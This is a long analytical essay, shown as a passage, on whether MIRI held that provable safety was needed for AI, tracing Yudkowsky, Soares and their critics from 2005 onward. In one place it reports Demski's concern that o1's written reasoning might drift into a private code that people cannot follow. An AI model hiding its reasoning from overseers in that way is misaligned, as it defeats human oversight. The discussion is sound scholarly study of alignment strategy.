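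Gleave called this "maybe a bit of a caricature" but "roughly MIRI's viewpoint". He thought it was productive for identifying problems, but saw only about a 10% chance that the real world was like this, in which case there was probably nothing people could do. He saw another 20–30% chance that people would solve AI safety by default unless they were completely careless. That left a large middle range in which safety research might make a difference.

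Gleave's 10% covers the hidden failures and the deception as well as the need for mathematics. It is not an estimate of whether a proof would work, and he did not mention proof at this point. Designing an AI from mathematical principles could mean proving a theorem about its safety, but it could also be done without one. Dewey's 10% was the chance that MIRI's research would help.

In his newsletter, Shah attributed the figure to Gleave and kept the hedge, referring to the problem being as hard as "(a caricature of) MIRI suggests". A reader then asked whether MIRI believed that a mathematical solution to alignment was the only solution, and whether it thought an AGI would cause human extinction without "a formal proof" of its safety. Gleave had referred to mathematical principles, and neither he nor Shah had described MIRI's view in the reader's terms. Outsiders could therefore come to think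 that MIRI required proof from an accurate summary of a researcher who had not quite said so.

Shah was an optimist who thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people who prioritize the long-term future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that gradual progress would let people correct AI systems while using them, and that the systems would probably fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause extinction. If progress came in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with much less confidence. He listed his greater doubt about "our ability to write proofs about fuzzy concepts" as one possible difference from more pessimistic researchers. He seems to have assumed that some of them were counting on such proofs.

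### Two claims about "proof-level guarantees"

In August 2019, a participant in a LessWrong discussion, apparently Shah, asked about the belief, which many people seemed to hold, that humanity needs "proof-level guarantees", or something close, before it builds powerful AI. The participant divided this belief into two claims. The *normative claim* is that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without a proof-level guarantee that it will be beneficial, given how bad extinction would be and how plausible the risk is. The *empirical claim* is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI without something like a proof that doing so will be beneficial.

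Each claim makes proof "necessary" in a different sense. Someone who thinks an unproved AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can reject the empirical claim, because catastrophe is unlikely, and still accept the normative one, because the risk is too high to take. The empirical claim is harder to hold alone, because if catastrophe is nearly inevitable, running the AI is irresponsible unless not running it would be about as bad.

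The questioner rejected the empirical claim and was unsure about the normative one, because powerful AI might reduce other dangers if it came sooner. The questioner thought the best short argument for the empirical claim was that a world-changing AI will be either very good or very bad, that bad outcomes are far more likely because human values are fragile, and that only a proof could rule out all the bad outcomes. This argument might be right if people had to write down a utility function and give it to a perfect maximizer, but they can build AI in other ways.

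When asked who actually believed the empirical claim, the questioner had nobody particular in mind and was describing a "vibe" from conversations. Some people had agreed with the empirical claim at first, but further discussion showed that they held the normative one. This suggests that MIRI could have acquired its reputation from listeners who heard that building AI without a proof would be reckless and remembered the speaker as predicting certain disaster.

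Another participant searched LessWrong and Arbital for a statement of the empirical claim. The closest match was Yudkowsky's 2012 remark that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". The participant noted that this remark was about proving that self-modification is stable, which is much narrower and easier to formalize than proving that an AI will be beneficial. The participant had not found a serious proposal to formalize and prove that an AI will be beneficial. At least one person in the discussion accepted the empirical claim, though mainly because a missing proof would suggest missing understanding.

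Someone also pointed to a formal verification event held by a MIRIx group, one of the local groups whose events MIRI funds. A MIRI staff member, apparently Bensinger, replied that MIRI did not choose the topics of these events. He had not polled MIRI's researchers, but as far as he knew, Soares and Yudkowsky did not see formal verification as "super relevant". He directed readers to several better accounts of what MIRI was looking for, including its comparison of alignment with rocket science. These emphasized "strong technical insight into the system" rather than machine verification of all its important properties. He usually thought of formal proofs as a means to that insight, and he repeated that some colleagues might disagree.

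The reply is useful evidence of what MIRI's two most important strategists thought, though it comes secondhand from a colleague. It addresses a narrower question than the one that started the discussion, because someone could consider formal verification of an AI's code irrelevant and still think it reckless to run the AI without a theorem about the stability of its goals. It also describes their opinions in 2019, seven years after Yudkowsky's remark about doom.

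### Later disputes

In a heated LessWrong argument in 2021, alignment researchers criticized MIRI mostly for other reasons. One complained that it dismissed almost everyone else's work, and that newcomers were anxious because they thought they had to master model theory or decision theory before they could contribute. He later apologized for his tone. He had also said that only Yudkowsky and some core MIRI staff believed prosaic alignment was impossible. Others objected to the word "impossible" because they understood Yudkowsky to think that people would almost certainly fail at prosaic alignment, which doesn't imply that it is impossible. The same correction applies to Shah, who wrote in his newsletter that MIRI thought prosaic alignment "probably impossible".

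The view that MIRI sought proof of safety reappeared in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) by Abram Demski, who had done the research at MIRI. Demski criticized OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Because OpenAI's training rewarded whatever reasoning led to better answers, he feared that the model's written steps might become a private code that people could not follow. He contrasted reliance on a language model's informal grasp of human concepts with MIRI's Agent Foundations program, which included the work that Dewey had assessed. He wrote that the program started from the idea that people can get meaningful guarantees only for formal systems. Since human values are informal, researchers would have to formalize them before they could get "formal safety guarantees".

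A reader objected that this was not MIRI's main concern, and quoted a passage that gave a different example of the central problem. In that example, an AI must make two strawberries identical at the cellular level without doing anything weird or disruptive. According to the passage, developers who need a full understanding of ethics to do this safely have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again.

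Demski accepted the correction and said he should have made it clearer that his description was "a caricature and not what anyone said at any point". But the strawberry example counts against only part of his description. It shows that MIRI did not think people had to formalize human values before they could build a safe and useful AI, but not whether MIRI would have been content to run the strawberry-making AI without a formal guarantee of its behavior.

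## MIRI's account: the goal was understanding

MIRI's staff explained their aims mostly by analogy, comparing AI alignment to early rocketry and computer security. In 2018 they publicly adopted the word "deconfusion" for the kind of progress they wanted. These explanations are the best support for the view that MIRI's goal was understanding. They all date from late 2015 or after, when Soares was running the institute, so they are better evidence for those years than for the decade before.

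### A Moon mission without calculus

MIRI published *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* on December 31, 2015. Two days later, Soares (2016) released a fuller version under the same title through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He asked readers to imagine people who learned to fly before anyone understood calculus or the motion of the planets, and who now want to land on the Moon.

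People trying to reach the Moon need a rocket that doesn't explode, equipment to keep the crew alive, and a landing site. They also need to know what path leads from the Earth to the Moon, because pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon will not get them there. Soares called this last problem rocket alignment. MIRI worked on its counterpart in AI, "how in principle to direct a powerful AI system towards a specific goal".

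Yudkowsky told the story at greater length in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue from October 2018. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", explains her research to Alfonso, a skeptic who thinks of rockets as "spaceplanes". Most elements of the two versions have a fairly clear counterpart in AI:

| In the rocket story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Building a rocket powerful enough to reach space | Making AI generally intelligent |
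| Strong materials, escape systems, life support | Safety engineering, such as early warnings and software that fails gracefully |
| Choosing where on the Moon to land | Deciding what a powerful AI should be used for |
| Plotting a path to the Moon | Alignment |
| Calculus and the theory of gravity | Basic theories that nobody has found yet |
| A cannonball that circles the Earth again and again | An agent that builds successors with the same goals, which do the same in turn |
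| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" by cannon | "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the logic-based programs of earlier decades |
| Evil spirits that take over spaceplanes | Popular fears of AI turning malevolent |

The two versions count as one explanation, which Yudkowsky already had by the end of 2015. Soares thanked him for the idea, and a later comment, apparently by a MIRI staff member, described the essay as a reworking of an early draft of the dialogue.

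### Why the researchers study a cannonball

Beth's colleagues start with a simplified problem. They want to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, supposing that the Earth is a perfect sphere with no atmosphere. Nobody in the story can solve this, but it is now a textbook exercise. A ball fired horizontally at speed v, close to the surface of a planet of radius R, stays at the same height if gravity supplies exactly the acceleration that circular motion requires:

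v² / R = g, so v = √(gR)

For the Earth, v is about 7.9 kilometers per second. In one second the ball falls 4.9 meters, but the ground curves away by the same amount over the 7.9 kilometers it travels, so the ball never lands. After about 84 minutes it is back where it started, at the same speed, and it goes around again.

No ordinary cannon is that powerful, and the formula doesn't tell anyone how to build an engine. But someone who understands the formula can also see why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, a question that puzzles Beth's colleagues, and can begin to work out a path to the Moon. Beth argues that anyone able to land a rocket softly on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

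Alfonso objects that real spaceplanes won't be fired from cannons. Beth says her institute knows this, and that he is drawing "much too direct of a line" between its current mathematics and future rockets. The institute studies cannons because people have been doing the mathematics of aiming them for centuries. Once her colleagues allow for changing thrust and air friction, they can't even prove that a rocket won't fly around the Earth in a perfect square. Beth adds that a simple case lets one researcher show another that a design would fail, whereas people who propose a complicated design tend to answer every criticism by saying that their rocket won't do that.

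Alfonso also asks why the institute is adding up many tiny vectors, and whether it expects future pilots to run out of them. Beth's colleagues keep needing to turn a formula for a rocket's acceleration into one for its position. They are inventing calculus to do this, but they call the problem "logical undiscreteness", a joke about MIRI's work on logical uncertainty.

Soares answered the same question about logical uncertainty itself. MIRI's concern was that the best theories of rational agents assume an agent who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine does, so the theories don't fit the systems people build. Soares wanted to understand those systems "well enough to justifiably conclude that they can be aligned", a phrase he added in the fuller version. MIRI was not picturing an AI that causes a disaster because it handles uncertainty about mathematics badly.

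He also proposed a benchmark. Suppose programmers had an extremely powerful computer, an internet connection, an automated factory and a lot of money. If they could get the computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible, Soares thought, a large share of alignment research would be complete. Diamonds are not what humanity most needs, but he thought that learning to direct a computer toward any chosen goal was harder than switching to the right goal afterward.

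### What the two versions say about proof

Soares mentions proof once in the essay, in a footnote about the term "AI safety engineering." The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had used it for the study of AI systems that can prove their safety to outsiders, and Soares notes that he uses it differently. In another footnote, he says that nobody should halt the space program to wait for a final theory of physics, because "We don't need a perfect understanding of gravity." The essay first appeared during a fundraiser, in a series introducing MIRI's research. If the strategy had depended on a proof of safety at that time, it would have been odd for MIRI not to tell donors.

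In the dialogue, Alfonso accuses Beth of reaching for the "warm, comforting blanket of mathematical reassurance", much like the critic in the caricature Yudkowsky complained about in 2012. Beth replies that nobody can be mathematically certain of a physical event. But if her colleagues could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, they might be able to add steering jets and get there in real life. She thinks the chance of success is currently about zero, so she isn't trying to raise it from 99% to 100%.

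Beth does insist on rigor. If people can "reason rigorously about why a rocket should definitely work in principle", she says, it might work in practice, and with anything less it definitely won't. Even for an idea that seems extremely solid, she would put the chance of success at only about 85% in the best conditions. She wants a sketch of how a simplified rocket would move, rather than "an absolute mathematical proof of empirical success". The sketch must be definite enough that the rocket's designer can't change what it means whenever someone finds a flaw.

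The dialogue rejects the demand for an outcome theorem and treats theorems about ideal cases as useful but not sufficient. It supports the reading that MIRI sought understanding, and does so much more directly than the essay. But Beth still considers rigorous reasoning necessary. She is as sure that work without it will fail as Goertzel's opponents were that AI without a provably Friendly design would lead to disaster. Someone who remembered only this part could easily conclude that MIRI wanted a proof.

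### Objections to the rocket analogy

In 2020 a LessWrong reader reviewed the dialogue and called it "pretty good", but thought it was unintentionally slanted in MIRI's favor. A rocket that misses the Moon doesn't destroy the world, so Alfonso could have asked why Beth didn't launch a few rockets and learn from the results. MIRI's answer is that people may not survive their first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI. The dialogue never makes this argument, so Beth's case for doing the theory first is incomplete.

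In the reviewer's sketch of how the argument might continue, a skeptic proposes experiments on AI slightly smarter than humans, held behind safeguards that only a much smarter AI could break. MIRI's defenders reply that the results might not apply to a much smarter AI. Karnofsky's worry about plans without feedback leads to the same disagreement, which the analogy doesn't help settle.

The reviewer also questioned how useful the theory would be. Someone who can calculate orbits knows what speed and direction a rocket needs, and an engineer can control both. An AI's behavior depends on how it reasons, what it perceives, and its goals. A theory of good reasoning covers only the first, and the reviewer wasn't sure what engineers could use it to adjust.

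As the reviewer noticed, the cannonball analogy is an imperfect fit for MIRI's work on agents that preserve their goals. Circling the Earth is only an exercise for people who want to reach the Moon, but keeping an AI's goals stable while it builds its successors is part of the safety problem itself. In 2012 Yudkowsky wanted a proof of that stability. The analogy therefore makes such a proof seem less directly relevant to a finished AI than he once thought.

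A deeper objection is that rocket scientists had exact laws of motion to discover, while intelligence may have no such laws. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews the debate over MIRI's theoretical research. It defines a precise theory as one that people can use to build further levels of theory, as physicists do, and an imprecise theory as closer to a helpful analogy. Shah expected that MIRI's theories would always be relatively imprecise. According to a summary of his views, Christiano saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy".

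MIRI's researchers partly agreed. Soares had acknowledged in the essay that some lines of research might turn out to be like studying aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. In 2018 he wrote that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to "compress nearly so well as calculus". Demski wrote the same year that he didn't think there was "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on the foundations because he was still confused even after accepting this, and because he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused.

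A commenter on the original essay pointed out that people did not fly to the Moon until they had calculus and celestial mechanics. The commenter compared MIRI to a tenth-century Chinese philosopher trying to make the Saturn V safe using what was known about fire arrows. The reply was that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which is hard but much easier than doing safety engineering on a Saturn V centuries in advance. This is a reasonable defense of starting with basic theory, if the theory exists. Soares later gave evolution as an example of capability coming before understanding, because it produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing.

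Some of these critics expected too much of the dialogue. A commenter, apparently a MIRI staff member, said it was meant to show how MIRI thought about its research "without trying to argue for those models". It did this for at least one LessWrong reader, who learned that MIRI studied decision theory because it revealed confusions, not because future AI systems would fail in those specific ways. Another reader, new to MIRI's research, came away less convinced of the research's value, partly because real AI researchers seemed likely to be more competent than the story's engineers.

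The analogy is good evidence of what MIRI hoped to gain from solving toy problems, because it states this explicitly, but it isn't evidence that the research was sound. Readers know that Newton's laws exist and that Beth is on the right track. They don't know whether there were similar laws for MIRI to find, or whether MIRI was on the right track.

### Safety stories

In November 2017 Yudkowsky published two dialogues about computer security, which he thought had lessons for alignment. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) begins with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so random testing would practically never find one, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. Passing tests on ordinary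 inputs is therefore weak evidence that the program is secure.

Coral, a security expert, distinguishes two ways of defending a file of passwords. With "ordinary paranoia", a programmer imagines someone reading the file and tries to prevent it, perhaps by encrypting the file and hiding the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The main defense then doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

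On Coral's account, the security of a system rests on a "safety-story", an explanation of why the system is safe. The story should have as few assumptions as possible, and they should be neutral statements of fact. "The attacker will fail to guess the password" is a hope, so Coral replaces it with two beliefs that someone can examine:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses.
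- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

The second belief rests on further facts: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, an attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow fewer than 780 billion guesses. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, so even an attack with a trillion guesses would have less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

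A safety story like this has much in common with a proof. Its conclusion follows from stated assumptions, like those that seL4's developers list, and a skeptic can check each step. But the argument need not be formal, and the reasons for believing the assumptions may come from experience. Coral also doesn't think a good story makes a system completely secure. She says people without a security mindset always fail if the system is at all complex, while people with one sometimes succeed.

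Yudkowsky added that he was trying to do something similar for AGI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with more basic statements. He gave two as an example: a particular training method will only produce networks with certain properties, and no network with those properties would figure out how to kill its programmers. He thought even these were too vague. If someone could justify both, they would have a specific argument that the AI won't kill its programmers, not just a general insight into how agents reason.

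The second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests that the same care may be needed for any complex system under strong "optimization pressures". These can come from an attacker or from inside the system, as when an AI searching for ways to achieve a goal finds one its designers never imagined. LessWrong's page *Security Mindset* describes a good security argument as one that has few assumptions, each of them very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. People who heard MIRI's staff describe this standard understandably thought they wanted a proof.

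### Deconfusion

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, gave the fullest account of what MIRI meant by deconfusion, which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too, but by twenty Soares had learned better concepts from later mathematicians. For example, adding eight items to the front of an endless list doesn't make it longer in the relevant sense, because every old item can move down eight places. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer.

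Soares emphasized that people can pass this kind of understanding on to others. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electromagnetism, guided by intuitions he could not formalize. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in a few equations that any physicist could learn. MIRI hoped to do something similar for alignment, so that future AGI developers would see the problem clearly. Soares wrote that solutions to MIRI's research problems were not supposed to tell these developers directly how to build an aligned AGI.

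Soares gave logical induction as an example from MIRI's own work. This method, published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares wrote that the result mattered to him because a few years earlier MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle, and now they could. He wasn't excited by any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper, and he didn't expect machine-learning researchers to use the method.

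Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2016, in a passage that Rice and Manheim reprint. He expected the techniques usable in a safe AI to have very simple cores, and thought the main benefit of research would come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. He contrasted the simple idea of a causal model with the complexity of proving all the clever things that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had said about them.

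If this was MIRI's aim, its papers did not explain it well. Soares apologized that his academic papers did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about. He often found "deep misunderstandings" among people who had tried to infer MIRI's motives from its papers. Readers who saw the theorems but not the confusion that prompted them might well assume that the theorems were the goal.

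Deconfusion was still meant to lead to something exact. Soares thought that the more powerful an AI was, the more precisely people would need to direct it, and he hoped for concepts clear enough to allow "rigorous safety engineering" by the time AGI arrived. One question he mentioned to potential recruits was whether there is a "loophole-free way" to put an upper limit on the optimization happening inside an optimizer, and a good answer would probably be a theorem. MIRI's newer projects also involved writing software to test intuitions and looking for transparent alternatives to existing methods of training neural networks.

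Rice and Manheim distinguish deconfusion from two more ambitious goals. The first is a theory precise enough to build an AI from the ground up, which would let people understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act. The second is a theory that would let them do this for any AI, including an opaque neural network. Deconfusion might help even if it produced no precise theory. Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who argued for deconfusion, and one, Demski, who thought that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. They found nobody there who argued for a theory that could predict every AI.

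None of these goals is to prove an AI safe, although Rice and Manheim mention the hope that a better understanding of agents will help people obtain guarantees. Their paper is useful evidence because it draws on many writers, including critics, and Bensinger commented on a draft. It also shows how much MIRI's defenders thought was at stake, since the arguments for all three goals include the claim that people can't align smarter-than-human AI without this research.

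It is hard to tell whether deconfusion is succeeding. Soares admitted that for the moment people had to judge it mainly by abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. In the same update, he announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help others build more capable AI. After 2018, outsiders therefore had much less of MIRI's research to compare with its stated aims.

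### The later denials

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently by Soares, called it "a common misconception" that pushing for proofs was a key part of MIRI's strategy. The post counted an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carried at most a 50% risk of killing over a billion people, and pointed out that this definition involves no "certainty" or "proof". The writer doubted that people would be able to prove much about such systems, and said that pushing for proofs had never seemed particularly fruitful to him.

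The 50% threshold comes from Yudkowsky. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he was not talking about "'provable' alignment" or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that met the threshold if it could carry out a "pivotal" task, one big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. An AI too weak to do anything important would be easy to make safe, but it would not stop others from building a dangerous one.

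A LessWrong reader asked whether AI researchers would be willing to release something so dangerous. The post answers that anyone who reached the threshold with a useful AGI would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk further. Yudkowsky's second security dialogue explains a similar idea using odds. If the odds of failure start at a million to one and each equal amount of work halves them, it takes about 20 halvings to reach a 50% risk, but only four or five more to reach 5%. Whether progress on alignment works like this is an open question.

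The post also compares the threshold to a circuit that is right 51% of the time. If its errors are independent, someone can run it about 13,500 times, take the majority answer, and be right about 99% of the time. But people can't do this with an AGI that may kill them on the first run, and copies of one design may all have the same flaw. The comparison shows how a slight advantage can be built on, but it doesn't show that a 50% risk would be easy to reduce.

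Someone could accept a 50% risk and still believe that only a theorem would bring the risk down that far, so the threshold alone is not evidence against the proof reading. But Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer cared what method people used, as long as they had "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill literally everyone. The remark about a misconception is more direct evidence, and it fits what Soares's colleague had said about him and Yudkowsky in 2019. If Soares wrote it, it is firsthand evidence of his own opinion and of MIRI's strategy under his leadership, though not of its strategy in 2008 or 2012.

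The most public denial is in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. It answers the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." The supplement says that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. It adds that even if one were possible, it probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

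Its example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Suppose someone has proved, from a computer's circuit diagram and the theoretical behavior of its transistors, that a program can't change memory cell 2. The program can still change it by rapidly changing cells 1 and 3, on either side, which disturbs cell 2 electrically. The proof is valid for ideal transistors, but real ones affect their neighbors.

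Rowhammer shows that a proof may not be sufficient for safety, and by answering "No" the supplement also denies that a proof is necessary. The supplement was written for a public debate in which critics could dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as demanding the impossible. It compares AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts, and says that disaster is the predictable result of building superintelligence with present knowledge. It rejects the need for a literal proof that the AI will be good, which is an outcome theorem. It does not discuss whether an AI's builders would need to prove something narrower, such as that the AI's goals will stay the same when it rewrites itself.

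## Did MIRI say that proof was necessary?

MIRI's staff made most of these denials after Soares took over in 2015. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser's writings from 2005 to 2014 are a better guide to the institute's position when Goertzel and Karnofsky criticized it. In the passages that readers and staff have cited since, neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser promised a proof that an AI's effects on the world would be good. But both wrote that an AI would fail without some kind of proof, and Yudkowsky usually meant a proof about the changes an AI makes to its own code.

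### From "one way" to "the only way"

In a September 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky explained what he hoped to get from proof. Engineers could already prove that a processor's design was correct, though no known algorithm could do so unaided within the age of the universe. People chose the lemmas (intermediate results that divide a proof into manageable parts), and a machine verified the proof. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do the same for rewrites of its own code, if it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He admitted that this might take a full AI, but that was what they were trying to design.

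In 2005, Yudkowsky described an approach in which the AI, not its designers, would prove that a rewrite was correct. He did not think such proofs would be certain, since the axioms might contradict each other. Their advantage was that, if the axioms were consistent, a very long proof was as reliable as a short one. He called this a hope, so he was describing a promising method and not a requirement.

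A month later, on the same mailing list, Richard Loosemore objected that "Proofs are for mathematicians." He compared asking for a proof about an AGI's behavior to asking for a proof that no tree could naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that a formally verifiable AGI would resemble software more than an organism. Wilson's reply shows that people were having this argument almost a year before Legg's post on unprovability and five years before Goertzel's essay, though it isn't evidence of the institute's own position.

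In a book chapter from about 2006, Yudkowsky returned to the example of computer chips. He argued that an AI that could invent large designs and check its steps with extreme reliability might keep its goals through many self-modifications. He called this "one way" for an AI to remain "knowably stable in its goals", which does not rule out others.

By the end of 2008 he could see no others. In October he used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" in a blog post without explaining it. In a comment that month, he wrote of a "Friendly AI that (provably correctly) self-improves". The comment is about how the AI changes itself, but a reader of the post could easily think he wanted to prove the finished AI Friendly.

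He was more explicit on December 3, during a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. In the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, he describes three ways that events might go:

- Programmers with little insight into intelligence find tricks that work and build a fast but crude mind. It improves itself until it understands intelligence, and then quickly becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario for an unfriendly AI.
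- Programmers with partial insight build a mind that performs many tasks well but can't redesign itself, so its progress depends on the researchers and may be fairly smooth.
- Programmers with strong insight build a mind that can modify itself "with deterministic precision", using "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

Yudkowsky wrote that the third was "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. So as far as he could tell at the time, proof was necessary. It would not be sufficient, since the goals that the AI preserves might be bad. "Provably noncatastrophic" is also a weaker standard than "provably correct", because a rewrite that failed to do what the AI intended could still be noncatastrophic if it did no irreparable damage.

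The passage supports both readings of MIRI's strategy. The programmers begin with "strong insight into intelligence", which makes the proofs possible. But Yudkowsky did not treat the proofs as optional. He imagined such an AI holding back from some improvements because nobody had verified its goal system well enough.

### A billion rewrites

Two days later Hanson suggested a less mathematical solution. If every project took the danger seriously, each could isolate its AI, test the AI's values, and develop it slowly enough to keep track of what was happening. Yudkowsky replied that this would not work, because the AI would have to make "a billion sequential self-modifications" without altering its ultimate goals. Those goals would also have to be exactly right, since one missing value could mean dystopia instead of utopia. He wrote that keeping the goals intact required "new math", that choosing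 them required more new math and very abstract thinking about values, and that if nobody had this math, "the game is lost automatically".

Needing new math is close to needing a proof when an AI rewrites itself, though the two are different. For the AI's goals to have a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 billion, if the risks are independent. Nobody could establish that by testing rewrites one at a time. Yudkowsky also asked for mathematics for choosing the goals, but he didn't mention a theorem there, so that request is closer to mathematical design than to proof.

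He also rejected testing because the context was "not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Many successful tests are good evidence about the next case only if that case comes from the same range of situations as the tests. An AI that has become far more intelligent than its programmers is in a situation they never tested. Hanson asked why people would learn nothing about an AI's later values by watching it develop through near-human levels. Karnofsky made a similar point about feedback in 2012.

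In a summary of his views from the same month, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky repeated that testing was "not sufficient to guarantee that values have been successfully transmitted". He thought the best researchers stood out partly because they could tell strong assurances from weak ones. Here he asked for strong assurance but did not say it had to be a proof.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in an early LessWrong discussion, where he did not require an AI to think in formal logic but wanted a proof before it began recursively modifying itself. A reader had reported that the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord told an AGI conference that the only safe AI would be a system based on a consistent logic, because people could then verify that certain undesirable statements were false in it. Yudkowsky thought Bringsjord might be right or wildly wrong, depending on what he meant, but rejected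 the words "the only". However, he was "pretty doubtful" of anyone attempting recursive self-modification, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself, without "logical proof of correctness to start with".

Another reader objected that people modify themselves all the time without any such proof, for instance by practicing football or developing gene therapies. The reply was that an AI could also do so without a proof, but that letting it try would be "irresponsibly dangerous". Participants in the 2019 discussion later separated this normative claim about proof from the empirical one. Yudkowsky had also made the empirical claim, when he told Hanson that the game was lost without the right mathematics.

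### "Doom is guaranteed"

Yudkowsky put this most bluntly in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, where he warned that with "no proofs at all, doom is guaranteed". In his view, a proof of stable self-modification would only give the AI a chance of working. He presented this as something he had "repeatedly said", so it was a considered view. As in December 2008, he treated proof as necessary but not sufficient.

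Elsewhere in the same reply, Yudkowsky made an exception for a version of Karnofsky's proposed "tool AI" that would be smarter than humans but would not improve itself. If people managed to build and run one, they "wouldn't have to solve problems that arise with self-modification". He thought this "unlikely, but not impossible", and they would still have to specify what counted as a good answer. His requirement for proof therefore depended on a forecast about what kind of AI people would build. Someone who expects people to control an AI's development at every step has much less reason to accept that requirement.

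The sentence also criticizes only projects with "no proofs at all", which leaves open how much a careful project would have to prove. Even so, it does imply that the institute considered proof necessary.

### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed their strategy with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser raised the subject of guarantees by comparing a Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose designers want "certain kinds of guarantees" about the limits of its behavior and choose a different architecture to get them. He called the analogy imperfect, and he did not say that every AI needed a formal proof.

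Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If someone drew a thousand good items from a barrel, and every draw really was independent and from the same mixture, he would bet that the next one would be good. He would also accept a statistical guarantee that a superintelligence had a 99.999% chance of working, but he did not believe that statistical testing could get anyone even to 90%.

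Yudkowsky therefore did not object in principle to an AI whose safety rested on something other than a proof. He wanted a very high probability of success and thought the other available methods could not provide it. New evidence about those methods could have changed his mind. This is consistent with his statement years later that he no longer cared how people got justified confidence in an AI.

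Amodei then said that everyone agreed a general AI was much more complicated than a Mars rover, but disagreed about whether to respond by trying harder for formal proofs or by thinking in more statistical terms. Yudkowsky accepted neither the existing formal methods nor a purely statistical approach. He thought first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, was a poor fit for the messy world outside a computer chip. He wanted theorems "about the reasoning processes and not about the environment".

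He then thought aloud about what such a theorem might be. One might first try to prove that the AI will always revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, but following the rule in full takes far too much computation. He thought that proving the AI approximates Bayes' rule probably wouldn't work either. Perhaps one could prove that each rewrite can be expected to improve the AI's reasoning without adding a new, independent chance of error. The AI's conclusions about the world would still only probably be right, but at the core of self-modification there would be "something that always works, because it is like theorem-proving".

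This is an internal theorem, and Yudkowsky was far from sure of its content. He gave up two stronger versions within a few sentences. He still wanted something as reliable as a proof to govern the rewrites, though he allowed that it might only resemble a proof. A LessWrong comment on the same research, apparently also by Yudkowsky, calls theorems an "obvious entry point" and adds that the final solution might not use them, though it might have "logic-like properties".

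The theorem would not have to cover the whole AI either. Amodei asked about a visual system that learned statistically, like a neural network. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include one in a Friendly AI if people understood its learning algorithm well and it only formed beliefs about the world. He became nervous about components that chose actions, especially if they could choose to change the AI's own code. He reasoned that an AI tends to discover mistaken beliefs when its predictions fail, but if an error changed a tenth of its goals, nothing in the outside world would show it that anything was wrong.

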